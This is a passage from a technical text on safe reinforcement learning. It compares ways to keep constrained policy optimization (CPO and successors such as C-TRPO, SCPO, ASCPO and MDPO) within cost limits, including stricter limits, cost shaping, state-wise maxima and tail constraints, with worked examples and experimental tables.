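A policy can pass all these tests and still exceed the limit in many episodes, like the feasible policy above whose cost is 105 in one episode out of five.

A histogram of costs from the 1,000 test episodes makes this case easy to recognize. A better critic, a larger batch or a smaller radius would help CPO meet the limit on average cost more exactly, but high-cost episodes could remain just as common. If even one episode with a cost of 105 is unacceptable, the designer has to change the constraint, for example by limiting the cost in individual states or in the worst episodes.

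## Leaving a margin and reshaping the trust region

If CPO keeps exceeding its cost limit, the simplest fix is to train it with a lower limit. More complex fixes change the cost function or the trust region.

### A stricter limit

If CPO's cost settles at 32 under a limit of 25, a limit of 18 should bring it down to about 25, provided the excess stays the same. When the excess comes from noise in the measured cost, a designer can calculate the margin. In the earlier example with 30 episodes per batch, the measured cost had a standard error of 4.6. To keep the true cost under 25 after 95% of updates, the limit must be 1.64 standard errors below 25, or about 17.5. With 200 episodes per batch, a limit of 22.1 is enough.

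How much reward is lost by lowering the cost limit depends on the task. On the circle task, Spoor and colleagues found that return falls steeply only below a cost of about 20, so lowering the limit from 25 to 20 would lose little reward, while lowering it to 10 would lose much more.

A margin is harder to leave when the real limit is zero. He, Zhao and Liu (2023), in *AutoCost*, trained CPO and PPO-Lagrangian on Safety Gym. With a limit of 0.5, the average cost fell to 0.5, but with a limit of 0 neither method eliminated violations. With negative limits, CPO came close to zero violations at −0.1 and reached zero at −1.0, but its reward dropped significantly.

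A negative cost limit works by switching CPO almost entirely to recovery steps, which ignore reward. Costs are never negative, so with a limit of −1.0 every policy has a cost gap c of at least 1. CPO takes an ordinary step only while c ≤ √(2δs). As the policy becomes safer, the batch contains fewer costs, so the cost gradient and s both shrink. Eventually c always exceeds the threshold, and every update is a recovery step. With a limit of −0.1, the gap can fall to 0.1, so ordinary updates can continue for longer.

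Recovery steps always have full length, so a policy that has stopped incurring costs keeps changing in directions that have little to do with cost or reward. This probably accounts for part of the lost performance.

Negative limits made little difference to PPO-Lagrangian. Its multiplier can already never fall when the limit is zero, because the cost is never below the limit. A negative limit only makes the multiplier rise a little faster.

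### Cost shaping

CPO's developers recommended a margin from the start, but built it into the cost. *Cost shaping* replaces the cost C with

C⁺ = C + Δ, where Δ ≥ 0.

In the 2017 experiments, Δ was the predicted probability that the agent would enter an unsafe state within the next T steps. A network with one hidden layer of 32 units made the prediction and trained on new data at every iteration. T was 5 for the point robot on the circle task and 20 for the ant and the humanoid. The point robot's gather task had no shaping because its runs lasted only 15 steps.

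The size of the margin depends on how the agent behaves. Suppose an ant leaves the corridor for ten steps, and a perfect predictor predicts this 20 steps ahead. Without discounting, the true cost is 10. The predictor adds 1 for each of the 20 steps before the exit and for nine of the steps outside, so the shaped cost is 39. A one-step excursion has a true cost of 1 and a shaped cost of 21. Shaping therefore penalizes the number of excursions more heavily than their length.

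It also makes rare costs easier to measure. If the ant leaves the corridor in only 2% of runs, most batches of 30 runs contain no exit, so CPO has no cost to reduce. A good predictor gives a probability of about 0.02 at each of the 20 steps before the dangerous point, which adds 0.4 to every run's cost. All 30 runs then contribute to the cost gradient, instead of one or none. The predictor can do this because it keeps its parameters between batches and so learns from the exits in many of them. For the same reason, it can lag behind a policy that has just learned to run faster, and it cannot predict a kind of accident that has never happened.

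The 2017 ablation compared the true cost return of CPO with and without shaping. Shaping generally improved compliance, and CPO's developers concluded that it almost fully compensated for the algorithm's approximation errors. Even without shaping, CPO nearly met its limits. The ablation compared only the policies' costs, not how much reward they lost to the margin. That loss could be large, since in the example above a limit of 10 on the shaped cost allows a true cost of only about 2.6.

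### Hand-made and searched cost functions

He and colleagues tried simpler ways of adding early warnings that needed no predictor. One cost function gave each step that brought the robot closer to the nearest obstacle a cost equal to the decrease in distance. With this function, CPO quickly reached zero violations but earned little reward, because a robot often has to approach an obstacle to get past it. PPO-Lagrangian did better, with almost no violations and a satisfactory reward.

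A variant also gave credit for moving away, and neither method eliminated violations with it. He and colleagues blamed the negative costs, which make a limit of zero meaningless. Without discounting, all the distances in the sum except the first and last cancel, so the total depends only on where the robot starts and finishes, not on whether it hits anything in between.

The main proposal, AutoCost, searches for the extra cost automatically. A network with 41 parameters maps the robot's distance sensor readings to this cost. The search starts with 50 random networks and trains both CPO and PPO-Lagrangian with each one. It keeps the 10% of networks that lead to the fewest violations or, once enough networks lead to none, the 10% with the highest reward. It then makes altered copies of these networks for the next round.

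The best network added a cost when the robot was right next to a danger zone. With this cost and a cost limit of zero, the point robot and the car had no violations after training, even on a task and with a type of obstacle that the search had not used. The added cost reduced reward, but by less than a hand-made margin three times as wide as the original, which also eliminated violations. The search took 54 hours, compared with about 4 for ordinary training on the same task.

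The searched cost resembles a negative limit because the network's output is always positive, so no policy can bring the total cost down to zero. In training, the total stayed above the limit. But the searched cost changes smoothly near a danger zone, which gives CPO a useful gradient even when the robot has stopped hitting anything. This may be why CPO lost less reward with the searched cost than with a limit of −1.0.

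CPO earned no meaningful reward on Doggo, the four-legged robot, with or without the searched cost, and a better cost function cannot help an agent that has not learned its task.

### A trust region that narrows near the limit

Stricter limits and shaped costs leave CPO's update as it was, so a policy well under its limit can still take a full step straight towards the boundary. Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025), in *Embedding Safety into RL*, instead change how the trust region measures distance. Their method, Constrained TRPO (C-TRPO), adds a term to the average KL divergence that grows as a candidate policy uses up the remaining margin:

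KL + β · [φ(m − a) − φ(m) + φ′(m) · a] ≤ δ.

Here m = d − J_C(π) is the current policy's margin, a is the surrogate change in cost, and β sets the strength of the extra term. The function φ is convex and becomes infinitely steep as its argument falls to zero. The bracket is the height of φ above its tangent at the current margin, so it is zero when a = 0. A candidate whose surrogate cost exceeds the limit counts as infinitely far away.

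Milosevic and colleagues suggest two choices for φ. With u = a/m as the fraction of the margin that a candidate uses, the bracket becomes

- −log(1 − u) − u for φ(x) = −log x, and
- m · (u + (1 − u) · log(1 − u)) for φ(x) = x log x.

The first grows without bound as u approaches 1. With β = 1 and δ = 0.01, it limits each update to 13.5% of the remaining margin. A policy that starts 20 under its limit would still be at least 4.7 under it after ten updates, as estimated by the surrogate.

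The second version, which they used in their experiments, reaches only m at the limit, although its slope becomes infinite there. As a result, its strength depends on the units of cost. If the margin is 10 per episode, one update can use about 4% of it. In a 1,000-step episode, the same margin is 0.01 per step, and in those units one update could use all of it. The logarithmic version avoids this problem because it depends only on the ratio a/m.

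To compute a step, C-TRPO replaces H with H + β · φ″(m) · bbᵀ and then uses TRPO's formula. There is no dual problem to solve. In the two-parameter example, CPO's trust region is a disc with one side cut off along a straight line. C-TRPO's is an ellipse, squeezed in the direction of the cost gradient. With φ(x) = x log x, β = 1 and δ = 0.5, the steps compare like this:

| Margin | CPO: reward gain | CPO: rise in cost | C-TRPO: reward gain | C-TRPO: rise in cost |
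|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.35 |
| 0.1 | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.11 |

At a margin of 1.2, CPO ignores the cost, while C-TRPO already turns away from it. As β approaches zero, C-TRPO's update approaches CPO's.

The quadratic approximation stays finite beyond the limit, so in the last row C-TRPO's step would raise the cost by slightly more than the margin, and the line search has to shorten it. With the logarithmic version, the ellipse never crosses the limit as long as 2δ is at most β. The ellipse is also symmetric, so it shortens steps that lower the cost as much as it shortens steps that raise it.

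### What C-TRPO guarantees

C-TRPO's distance uses a surrogate for each candidate's cost because the true cost isn't known in advance. If the distance used the true cost and the agent solved every update exactly, a run that started with a safe policy would never violate its limit. Using the surrogate loses most of that guarantee.

This leaves CPO's worst-case bound with a smaller radius, because the extra term uses up part of δ and only the rest is available for KL divergence. If the term uses half of δ, the factor multiplying ε_C with the ant experiments' settings falls from about 5,600 to about 4,000, which is still far too large for the bound to be informative.

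Milosevic and colleagues prove the stronger result that, with infinitely small steps, a run that starts safe stays safe and converges to the best safe policy. If several policies tie for best, it converges to the one closest to the starting policy, and that policy is exactly at as few of the safety limits as possible. The proof requires exact gradients, finite numbers of states and actions, and a parameterization that can represent every policy and move freely between them. A table of action probabilities meets the last condition, but a small neural network controlling a walking robot generally doesn't.

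### When the estimate puts the policy over the limit

The extra term has no meaning once the measured cost exceeds the limit, because the margin is then negative. C-TRPO then takes CPO's recovery step, but with *hysteresis*, meaning that recovery continues until the measured cost falls to a threshold below the limit. In the experiments, this threshold was 80% of the limit, or 20 for a limit of 25. Without it, a policy could return to the safe side with almost no margin, where the ellipse is so narrow that the policy gets stuck.

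Hysteresis makes false alarms more harmful. In the earlier example, a policy with a true cost of 22 appears to exceed a limit of 25 in about one batch in four, which triggers recovery. In a second batch from the same policy, there would be only about a one-in-three chance that the measured cost is 20 or less, so the agent often gives up reward for several updates to correct a violation that did not occur.

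When the limit is zero, the margin can never be positive, so C-TRPO cannot use its reshaped trust region. Kanwar and colleagues included C-TRPO in their comparison at that limit, so their results provide little evidence about how well the reshaped trust region performs.

### C-TRPO in experiments

Milosevic and colleagues compared C-TRPO with nine other methods on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, using a cost limit of 25, five seeds and 10 million training steps. Besides final reward and cost, they measured *cost regret*, which adds up how far the cost exceeded the limit at each update. Safe updates count as zero, so they cannot offset unsafe ones.

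| Task | CPO reward | CPO cost | CPO regret | C-TRPO reward | C-TRPO cost | C-TRPO regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed limit | 3,107 | 25.1 | 1,324 | 3,099 | 18.8 | 244 |
| Half-cheetah, speed limit | 2,824 | 23.1 | 1,142 | 2,834 | 20.0 | 105 |
| Humanoid, speed limit | 5,570 | 16.2 | 117 | 5,513 | 12.2 | 186 |
| Hopper, speed limit | 1,696 | 25.7 | 3,568 | 1,669 | 20.4 | 1,056 |
| Racing car, circle | 29.8 | 23.1 | 2,247 | 30.3 | 21.7 | 1,466 |
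| Point, goal | 20.4 | 28.2 | 2,532 | 20.9 | 29.6 | 2,460 |
| Point, push | 0.7 | 28.9 | 2,701 | 0.9 | 27.1 | 2,626 |
| Car, button | 1.1 | 33.5 | 6,067 | 1.0 | 36.8 | 6,300 |

C-TRPO reduced regret by 70% to 91% on the ant, half-cheetah and hopper, with almost no loss of reward. On the last three tasks, where robots must avoid obstacles, its regret was within 4% of CPO's and its final cost exceeded the limit. A narrower trust region can help an agent slow its approach to a limit on its own speed, but it does not help the agent predict collisions in a layout it has never seen.

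The lower threshold for recovery explains only part of the improvement. When Milosevic and colleagues added it to CPO and removed it from C-TRPO, C-TRPO still had the lower regret. The threshold made both methods safer and slightly reduced C-TRPO's return. In a separate test on the ant, adding more random noise to the cost critic's predictions increased regret.

Belouadah and colleagues found a larger loss of reward when they ran C-TRPO themselves. It stayed within the limit on the speed-limit tasks but earned less than CPO on all seven tasks where the two can be compared. The largest gap was on the humanoid, where C-TRPO earned 5,451 and CPO earned 6,213. On the point robot's button task, C-TRPO had a lower return than CPO (6.5 against 7.0) and a higher cost (28.9 against 25.0). C-TRPO's advantage on speed limits therefore looks reliable, but the claim that it loses no reward does not.

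### Reaching the limit too early

Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025), in *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization*, argue that staying safe during training can increase the final reward, although designers usually expect it to do the opposite. A policy's cost depends on its network's parameters in a complicated way, so the boundary of the safe region is curved and may have dents. An agent that reaches the boundary early has to follow it from there, and can get stuck in a dent where every small change either lowers the reward or breaks the cost limit. Staying in the interior for longer lets the agent go around such dents.

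The *central path* is a route of this kind. It consists of the policies that maximize

J(π) − (1/t) · D(π, π₀)

as t grows, where D is a distance like C-TRPO's and π₀ is the starting policy. At first the distance term dominates and keeps the policy well inside the limit. Its weight then shrinks to zero, so the path ends at a solution of the original problem. A fixed barrier would instead leave the final policy permanently short of the limit.

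Their algorithm, C3PO, approximates this path with a penalty added to PPO's objective. Each update maximizes

surrogate return − κ · max(0, a − min(m, w · m)),

where a and m are again the change in cost and the margin. With w = 0.05, an update can use 5% of the remaining margin without penalty. Starting 20 under the limit, a policy that always used its full allowance would take 59 updates to come within 1 of it. When the policy is over the limit, m is negative and the minimum is m itself, so the penalty applies until the whole excess is gone. C3PO therefore needs no separate recovery step. With w = 1 it becomes P3O, the earlier penalty method that also appeared in the FCPO tests.

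Among the methods that stayed within the cost limit, C3PO had the highest reward on two of the eight tasks, the hopper and the point robot's pushing task. On the racing car's circle task, it had a reward of 25.9 against P3O's 0.9, and a lower cost. But on the half-cheetah its reward was 2,458 against C-TRPO's 2,841, and on two obstacle tasks it ended far over the limit, with costs of 37.9 and 53.4.

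These results don't show that C3PO outperforms P3O because it reaches the cost limit later. C3PO changes its penalty weight κ on a schedule during training, which could explain its lead instead. The paper describes the training curves that illustrate the benefit as hand-picked. C3PO also often never reached the limit. Its final cost was 1.2 on the humanoid and 5.0 on the racing car, although both had a limit of 25.

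The earlier comparison of CPO and C-TRPO also casts doubt on the argument. C-TRPO, unlike CPO, is meant to follow the central path, yet their final rewards were nearly equal on most tasks. If hitting the boundary early often trapped an agent, CPO should have done noticeably worse.

Theory does not settle the question either. The proofs about the central path apply to finite problems with a convex safe region, where reaching the limit early does no lasting harm. The C3PO paper proves that the method's penalty can reproduce the solution of a single constrained update, but it does not prove that a sequence of updates avoids poor local optima. A direct test would vary only w, keeping κ fixed, and record when each run reaches the limit and its final reward.

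### Matching the remedy to the error

A stricter limit is suitable when the cost steadily exceeds the intended limit, whatever the cause, or when the measured cost gap is noisy. It is a poor choice when mismatched units make a run alternate between reward steps and recovery steps, because the run would still alternate around the lower limit and lose reward in every cycle.

Shaping suits rare costs, provided the agent has enough near misses to train a predictor. If the policy overshoots as it approaches a fixed boundary or a speed limit, C-TRPO is the better-supported remedy, though hysteresis alone is easy to try first. When only the worst episodes are too costly, the tail of the cost distribution still needs its own limit, whichever of these methods is used.

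The best way to handle bias in the critic is to correct the critic itself. Lowering the cost limit can offset a constant bias, but the bias may change as the policy learns. Shaping the cost does not avoid the problem, because a critic still has to predict the shaped cost.

The main remedy for noise in the cost gradient is larger batches, because C-TRPO narrows its trust region along the same noisy gradient that CPO uses. In the three-parameter example with a noise of 2 and a margin of 0.5, CPO's step raises the true cost by 0.77. C-TRPO's step, with the settings from the table of steps above, raises it by 0.70, compared with 0.35 without the noise.

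## Limiting the cost in every state

A limit on summed cost treats one crash with a cost of 25 the same as 25 light touches with a cost of 1 each. Eckel and colleagues criticize the usual cost return for this reason. A sum is the right measure for damage that accumulates, such as wear on a motor, but not for driving too close to pedestrians, because keeping well away from one does not make up for driving too close to another.

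A *state-wise constraint* requires the cost of every step to stay at or below a limit w. The discounted sum of costs then cannot exceed w/(1 − γ), which is 10 when w = 0.1 and γ = 0.99. But limiting the sum to 10 doesn't enforce the limit on each step, because a policy could incur the whole 10 in one step.

### Why not one constraint per state

A direct approach would give CPO's update a separate cost limit for every state. A robot's states are continuous, so there are infinitely many, and almost all of them appear in a batch at most once. Setting one limit per time step makes the number of limits finite, but an episode of 1,000 steps still needs 1,000 of them. The dual problem would then have 1,001 multipliers, and the program would have to estimate 1,000 cost gradients and run conjugate gradient on each. In a batch of 30 episodes, each gradient would be estimated from only 30 recorded states.

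In *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023) calculated that the computation needed to limit each step's cost separately would grow faster than the square of the number of parameters plus the number of steps, even if reward and cost were linear in the parameters. Their algorithm, SCPO, instead limits the highest cost of any step in an episode.

### The running maximum

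CPO needs a quantity that adds up over time, and a maximum does not. SCPO gets around this by recording M, the highest cost so far in the episode, and replacing each step's cost C with its *increment* over M:

D = max(C − M, 0).

M starts at zero and grows by D after each step. For an episode with costs of 0, 2, 1 and 3, the calculation is:

| Step | Cost C | Highest earlier cost M | Increment D |
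|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The increments sum to 3, the highest cost in the episode, while the costs sum to 6. The expected sum of increments, J_D(π), is therefore the expected maximum cost, and CPO can constrain it like any other cost return.

SCPO differs from CPO in two details. The increment depends on earlier costs, so M has to be part of the state for the critic to predict whether a cost of 1 will raise the maximum by 1 or leave it unchanged. SCPO also leaves the increments undiscounted, because with γ = 0.99 a crash at step 500 would count for less than 1% of its true cost.

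If every cost is either 0 or 1, J_D is the probability that an episode contains any violation. A limit of 0.05 then allows a violation in one episode out of 20.

Limiting the expected maximum cost in an episode is stricter than limiting the expected cost of each step. Suppose every episode has 100 steps, and one of them, chosen uniformly at random, costs 1 while the rest cost 0. Each step has an expected cost of 0.01, but the expected maximum is 1.

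The construction also has a loophole. Once a robot has gone 20 cm into a danger zone, it can go 20 cm into every later danger zone in the same episode without raising the maximum. With costs of 0 and 1, no collision after the first raises the maximum.

### The update and its bound

SCPO searches the trust region for the policy with the highest surrogate return among those that satisfy

J_D(π) + E[Σₜ A_D(sₜ, a)] + 2T · ε_D · √(δ/2) ≤ w.

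T is the number of steps in an episode. The states, which now include M, come from the current policy π, and the actions come from the new policy π′. A_D is the advantage for increments, and ε_D is the counterpart of CPO's ε_C. The first two terms are the surrogate for the new policy's expected maximum. The third term is a margin for the surrogate's error, and CPO leaves this margin out of its practical update. SCPO then solves the same linear and quadratic approximation as CPO, with the same recovery step and line search.

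The margin comes from a version of CPO's bound for episodes of fixed length:

J_D(π′) ≤ J_D(π) + E[Σₜ A_D(sₜ, a)] + 2T · ε_D · E[Σₜ TV(sₜ)].

Because the total variation is also summed over T steps, the error term grows with the square of the episode's length, just as CPO's grows with 1/(1 − γ)².

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the expected maximum never exceeds w after an update, but the margin they use is too small to guarantee this. They replace the summed total variation with √(δ/2), which bounds the average but not the sum. If δ limits the average KL divergence per state, as in CPO, the margin should be T times as large. With their settings of T = 1,000 and δ = 0.02, it would increase from 200 · ε_D to 200,000 · ε_D.

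Even the smaller margin would be hard to enforce. In the experiments w was zero, and a policy with no violations cannot lower its expected maximum any further, so any positive margin makes the update problem infeasible.

To test how tight their bound is, Zhao and colleagues compared it with the true expected maximum during training on one task. The bound was too low at first, and later exceeded the true value by about 0.001. With a margin of 200 · ε_D, that gap would require an ε_D of about 0.000005. This is implausibly small for the largest change in any state, so the plotted quantity was probably an estimate with a much smaller error term. The comparison shows the surrogate was accurate on that task, but doesn't confirm the worst-case guarantee.

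A correct margin would still limit only the *expected* maximum cost. If 99 episodes have no cost and one has a maximum step cost of 5, the average maximum is 0.05. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a policy in use can still violate constraints, and recommend a separate safety monitor for critical applications.

### A critic with mostly zeros to learn from

SCPO's critic predicts how much further the maximum will rise before the episode ends. In the four-step example, the correct predictions are 3, 3, 1 and 1 before each step, and 0 after the last. In a long episode the maximum often comes early. If it comes at step 50 of 1,000, the remaining 950 training targets are all zero, and a network that always predicts zero is right 95% of the time. An ordinary cost critic is less prone to this problem, because its targets stay above zero until the last cost of the episode.

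Zhao and colleagues therefore discard zero targets at random until there are as many zero targets as non-zero ones. On a task where a drone had to avoid eight spherical danger zones, this raised the reward and brought the cost close to zero. Repeating the non-zero targets instead did not give promising results.

Discarding zeros also biases the critic. Suppose that from some state the maximum rises by 1 in 5% of episodes and not at all in the rest. The correct prediction is 0.05, but if the program discards zeros until half of that state's targets are non-zero, the critic learns to predict 0.5. Exaggerated predictions of danger can make a policy more cautious, so the experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from a better fit.

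### SCPO in experiments

The tests used an extended version of Safety Gym with 14 combinations of robots and obstacles. In each, a robot had to reach a goal, which ended the episode. Entering a danger zone incurred a cost equal to the robot's depth inside it, and hitting a pillar incurred a cost of 1. The baselines included CPO, several Lagrangian methods, and "safety layers" that correct each action before the robot takes it. One of the Lagrangian methods, FAC, is meant for state-wise limits. It uses a network to compute a different multiplier for every state, as Zhao and colleagues explain in their description of the GUARD benchmark.

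All methods had a cost limit of zero. Most robots trained for 6 million steps, and the ant and a two-legged walker for 30 million. These are some of the final results, averaged over two seeds. The costs are sums per episode:

| Task | CPO return | CPO cost | FAC return | FAC cost | SCPO return | SCPO cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, 8 danger zones | 2.64 | 0.294 | 2.66 | 0.482 | 2.58 | 0.143 |
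| Point, 4 pillars | 2.57 | 0.552 | 2.61 | 0.322 | 2.54 | 0.006 |
| Point, 8 pillars | 2.64 | 0.566 | 2.57 | 0.426 | 2.42 | 0.259 |
| Swimmer, 8 danger zones | 2.63 | 0.420 | 2.60 | 0.561 | 2.56 | 0.153 |
| Drone, 8 danger zones | 2.42 | 0.694 | 2.46 | 0.107 | 2.38 | 0.048 |
| Ant, 8 danger zones | 2.61 | 0.133 | 2.62 | 0.096 | 2.59 | 0.033 |
| Walker, 8 danger zones | 2.62 | 0.178 | 2.59 | 0.128 | 2.58 | 0.055 |

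SCPO's cost was 52% to 99% lower than CPO's, but its return was also 1% to 9% lower. The two methods took about the same computing time.

These results use a limit of zero, so they don't show whether SCPO can hold the maximum cost at a chosen positive level. Because costs are never negative, a limit of zero on either the maximum or the sum requires that no step has any cost. The experiment therefore compares two training signals for the same requirement. The maximum may be the better signal because it does not grow when a violation lasts longer, so a few long violations have less influence on the cost gradient.

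The tables also report summed cost and average cost per step, but not the maximum. Zhao and colleagues plotted the maximum only for SCPO, on the ant and walker tasks. The average per step can mislead when episodes differ in length. On a humanoid task, SCPO had a higher summed cost than several baselines but the lowest cost per step, because its agent took longer routes around the danger zones.

The loss of return is small partly because of how the tasks define reward. At each step, a robot's reward is the distance it has moved closer to the goal, plus 1 on arrival. These distances add up to the starting distance whatever route the robot takes, so a long detour doesn't reduce its total reward. The same caution would reduce return more in a task that rewards speed.

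### Aiming at the worst episodes

The successor to SCPO tries to limit the maximum in most episodes instead of on average. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, call it ASCPO. If X is the highest cost in an episode, ASCPO requires

E[X] + k · Var[X] ≤ w.

The justification is Cantelli's inequality, by which a quantity exceeds its mean by more than t standard deviations with a probability of at most 1/(1 + t²). Setting t to k times the standard deviation turns the margin into k times the variance. X then stays within the limit with a probability of at least

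1 − 1/(1 + k² · Var[X]).

This probability shrinks to zero as the variance does, so the theory assumes that no policy's variance falls below some positive minimum. This assumption fits the experiments badly because they again used a limit of zero, and a policy that reaches that limit has zero variance.

The guarantee also depends on the units of cost. Suppose a robot's greatest depth inside a danger zone averages 0.2 m, with a standard deviation of 0.05 m. With k = 7, the value used in the experiments, the margin is 0.0175 m and the guaranteed probability is only 11%. Measuring the same depth in centimetres gives a margin of 175 cm and a guaranteed probability of 99.9%. With a margin of k standard deviations, k = 7 would guarantee a probability of 98% in any units.

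Before each update, ASCPO predicts the new policy's variance as well as its mean. It splits the variance into two parts, the variation between episodes with the same starting state and that between the averages for different starting states, and derives an upper bound for each. These bounds contain maxima over all states, which are difficult to estimate. The program that produced the results replaces some of these maxima with averages and others with hand-tuned constants, so the guarantee does not cover it.

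ASCPO also changes how the critic learns. Within one episode, the remaining rise in the maximum cannot increase, so Zhao and colleagues penalize the critic whenever its predictions rise from one step to the next. On four test tasks, the penalty brought the cost close to zero sooner. But the critic predicts an average over possible futures, which can rise. In the two-decision task with both probabilities at 0.1, the expected maximum is 1 in state 1 and 10 in state 2. A correct critic's prediction therefore rises tenfold when the agent takes the first risky action, which is when a warning is most useful.

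The experiments covered 19 tasks, now including "ghosts", which are moving danger zones. The results below again come from two seeds:

| Task | CPO return | CPO cost | SCPO return | SCPO cost | ASCPO return | ASCPO cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, 1 danger zone | 2.39 | 0.032 | 1.26 | 0.002 | 2.34 | 0.001 |
| Point, 1 ghost | 2.37 | 0.022 | 1.46 | 0.000 | 2.40 | 0.000 |
| Point, 8 danger zones | 2.44 | 0.196 | 2.37 | 0.092 | 2.48 | 0.041 |
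| Point, 8 pillars | 2.41 | 0.845 | 2.39 | 3.256 | 2.42 | 0.434 |
| Swimmer, 1 danger zone | 2.45 | 0.091 | 2.39 | 0.089 | 2.45 | 0.000 |
| Swimmer, 8 danger zones | 2.44 | 0.811 | 2.46 | 1.009 | 2.49 | 0.763 |

ASCPO had the lowest cost of the three on every task except the one with a ghost, where it tied with SCPO. Its return was never more than about 2% below CPO's. ASCPO helped little on the swimmer's hardest task, where TRPO, which ignores cost, had a cost of 0.775.

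SCPO looks much weaker here than in the earlier paper. On the point robot's two tasks with a single obstacle, its return was between half and two thirds that of the other methods, which suggests that the robot often stayed away from the goal. Its cost on the pillar task was almost four times CPO's. The loophole would produce this result, since a robot that has already hit one pillar can hit others freely. But in the earlier tests, SCPO's cost on the same kind of task was 0.259, less than half of CPO's, and two seeds are too few to determine why the results differ.

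Zhao and colleagues also combined return, summed cost and cost per step into one score, and ASCPO scored far higher than every other method. The score divides TRPO's cost by each method's cost, so it grows without bound as the method's cost approaches zero. On the ghost task, TRPO's cost was 0.085 and ASCPO's rounded to 0.0000, which makes the ratio more than 1,700. A few easy tasks can therefore determine the average over all 19.

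The spread of costs between episodes is better evidence that the method serves its purpose. On four tasks, Zhao and colleagues ran the trained policies for another 30,000 steps with each of three seeds. ASCPO had the lowest average cost per episode and kept the highest cost low. A limit on the variance should have this effect, whether or not the formal probability holds.

### Limiting the maximum and the sum together

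Many robots need limits on both the total cost of an episode and the cost of each step. *MDPO* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained simulated robot hands, some of them on arms, to manipulate objects with a limit of 35 on the summed cost of an episode and a limit of 1 on the cost of any step. At the discount factor of 0.998, the limit per step guarantees only that the discounted sum stays below 500, so the limit on the sum is still needed. The limit on the sum also closes SCPO's loophole, because repeated violations add to the sum even when they leave the maximum unchanged.

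MDPO uses SCPO's increments but not its dual problem. Each update first improves reward with PPO, then lowers both kinds of cost while keeping the policy close to PPO's result. Each cost has its own adjustable weight, as in a Lagrangian method. The weight for the maximum responds to the 95th percentile of the episodes' highest costs, so a few bad episodes can raise it even when the average is low.

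On five tasks, with three seeds each, MDPO generally kept the summed cost below or near its limit and had few violations per step. Some comparison methods met the limit on the sum but still broke the limit on single steps. Zhou and colleagues also tested MDPO on two of the tasks with one limit removed at a time. Short violations became more common without the single-step limit. When they removed the limit on the sum instead, violations stayed rare, but the robot learned its task more slowly and less steadily.

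Zhou and colleagues replaced the original tasks' costs of 0 and 1 with costs that rise gradually with the severity of the violation. This change matters for any positive state-wise limit. With the original costs, for example, a limit of 1 on each step would allow every violation.

### When a state-wise limit is worth the reward

A state-wise limit makes most sense when a single bad moment can do irreversible harm and the robot can do its job without such moments. It fits poorly when every step has some unavoidable cost. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested agents that had to reach a goal while using as little of a resource as possible. Two methods with constraints stricter than an average became so cautious that in some cases they almost never reached the goal, while limits on the expected cost worked much better. Neither method was SCPO, but a limit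 on the maximum would have a related problem because it doesn't limit the total the agent uses.

The price in reward can be high even when zero violations is a sensible goal. Kanwar and colleagues measured the share of episodes without any violation for agents trained with a cost limit of zero:

| Task | CPO reward | CPO safe episodes | SB-TRPO reward | SB-TRPO safe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
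| Point, goal | −1.3 | 86% | 1.6 | 68% |
| Car, goal | −0.73 | 82% | 1.4 | 66% |
| Hopper, speed limit | 880 | 100% | 860 | 100% |
| Swimmer, speed limit | −3.8 | 99% | 48 | 98% |

With a limit of 25 on the summed cost, CPO achieved a reward of between 20 and 23 on the point robot's goal task in three of the studies described earlier. Those tests differed in more than the limit, but the gap is too large to ignore. Among randomly placed obstacles, both methods lost nearly all of the reward and still violated the constraint in at least one in seven episodes. On the speed-limit tasks, where the robot controls the source of the cost, almost every episode was safe, and SB-TRPO still learned to move.

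If brief, shallow violations do no harm, a small positive limit on the maximum is a compromise between these extremes. A robot allowed to go 5 cm into a danger zone can pass close to its edge, which a limit of zero forbids, but cannot save time by driving through the middle. *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (2026) distinguishes state-wise limits from *chance constraints*, which cap the probability of a violation, and from constraints that must hold with probability 1. SCPO constrains an average, so a 5 cm limit would still allow some deeper excursions if shallower ones offset them. A designer who cannot accept these deeper excursions needs one of the stricter kinds of constraint.

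## Limiting the tail of the cost distribution

A chance constraint allows the total cost of an episode to exceed the limit d only with a small probability. It suits cases where harm begins once something that builds up, such as heat in a motor, passes a threshold. A limit on the highest cost of any step would not prevent a slow build-up, and a limit on the average total would still allow some very costly episodes.

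Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, note that standard evaluations report cost only as an average. They call a policy tail-safe if the average cost of its worst 10% of episodes is within the limit. The earlier policy, which costs 105 in one episode out of five and 5 in the rest, meets a limit of 25 on average but has a tail cost of 105. In the tests reported in *BCPPO* (2026), 18 of 175 trained policies met the limit on average while their measured tail cost exceeded it. Most combinations of method and task did not show this gap, so the average is often an adequate guide, but confirming that requires measuring the tail cost.

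### Measuring the tail

Let Z be the total cost of an episode, d the cost limit, and α the tolerated probability of exceeding it. The *value-at-risk* (VaR) is the lowest level that Z exceeds with probability at most α, so requiring VaR ≤ d is equivalent to requiring P(Z > d) ≤ α. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) defines the *conditional value-at-risk* (CVaR) as the average cost over the worst fraction α of outcomes. The CVaR is never below the VaR, so a policy that keeps its CVaR within d also satisfies P(Z > d) ≤ α.

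Suppose a policy's episodes have a mean cost of 15 and a standard deviation of 5, the limit is 25, and the designer tolerates a probability of 5%. The verdict depends on the measure:

| Requirement | Result for this policy | Allowed | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cost | 15 | 25 | Yes |
| Probability of exceeding 25, normal distribution | 2.3% | 5% | Yes |
| CVaR, normal distribution | 25.3 | 25 | No |
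| Probability of reaching 25, any distribution | Up to 20% | 5% | No |

If the costs follow a normal distribution, the limit is two standard deviations above the mean, and 2.3% of episodes exceed it. The worst 5% of a normal distribution average 2.06 standard deviations above the mean, so the CVaR is 15 + 2.06 · 5 ≈ 25.3.

The last row makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. Cantelli's inequality gives

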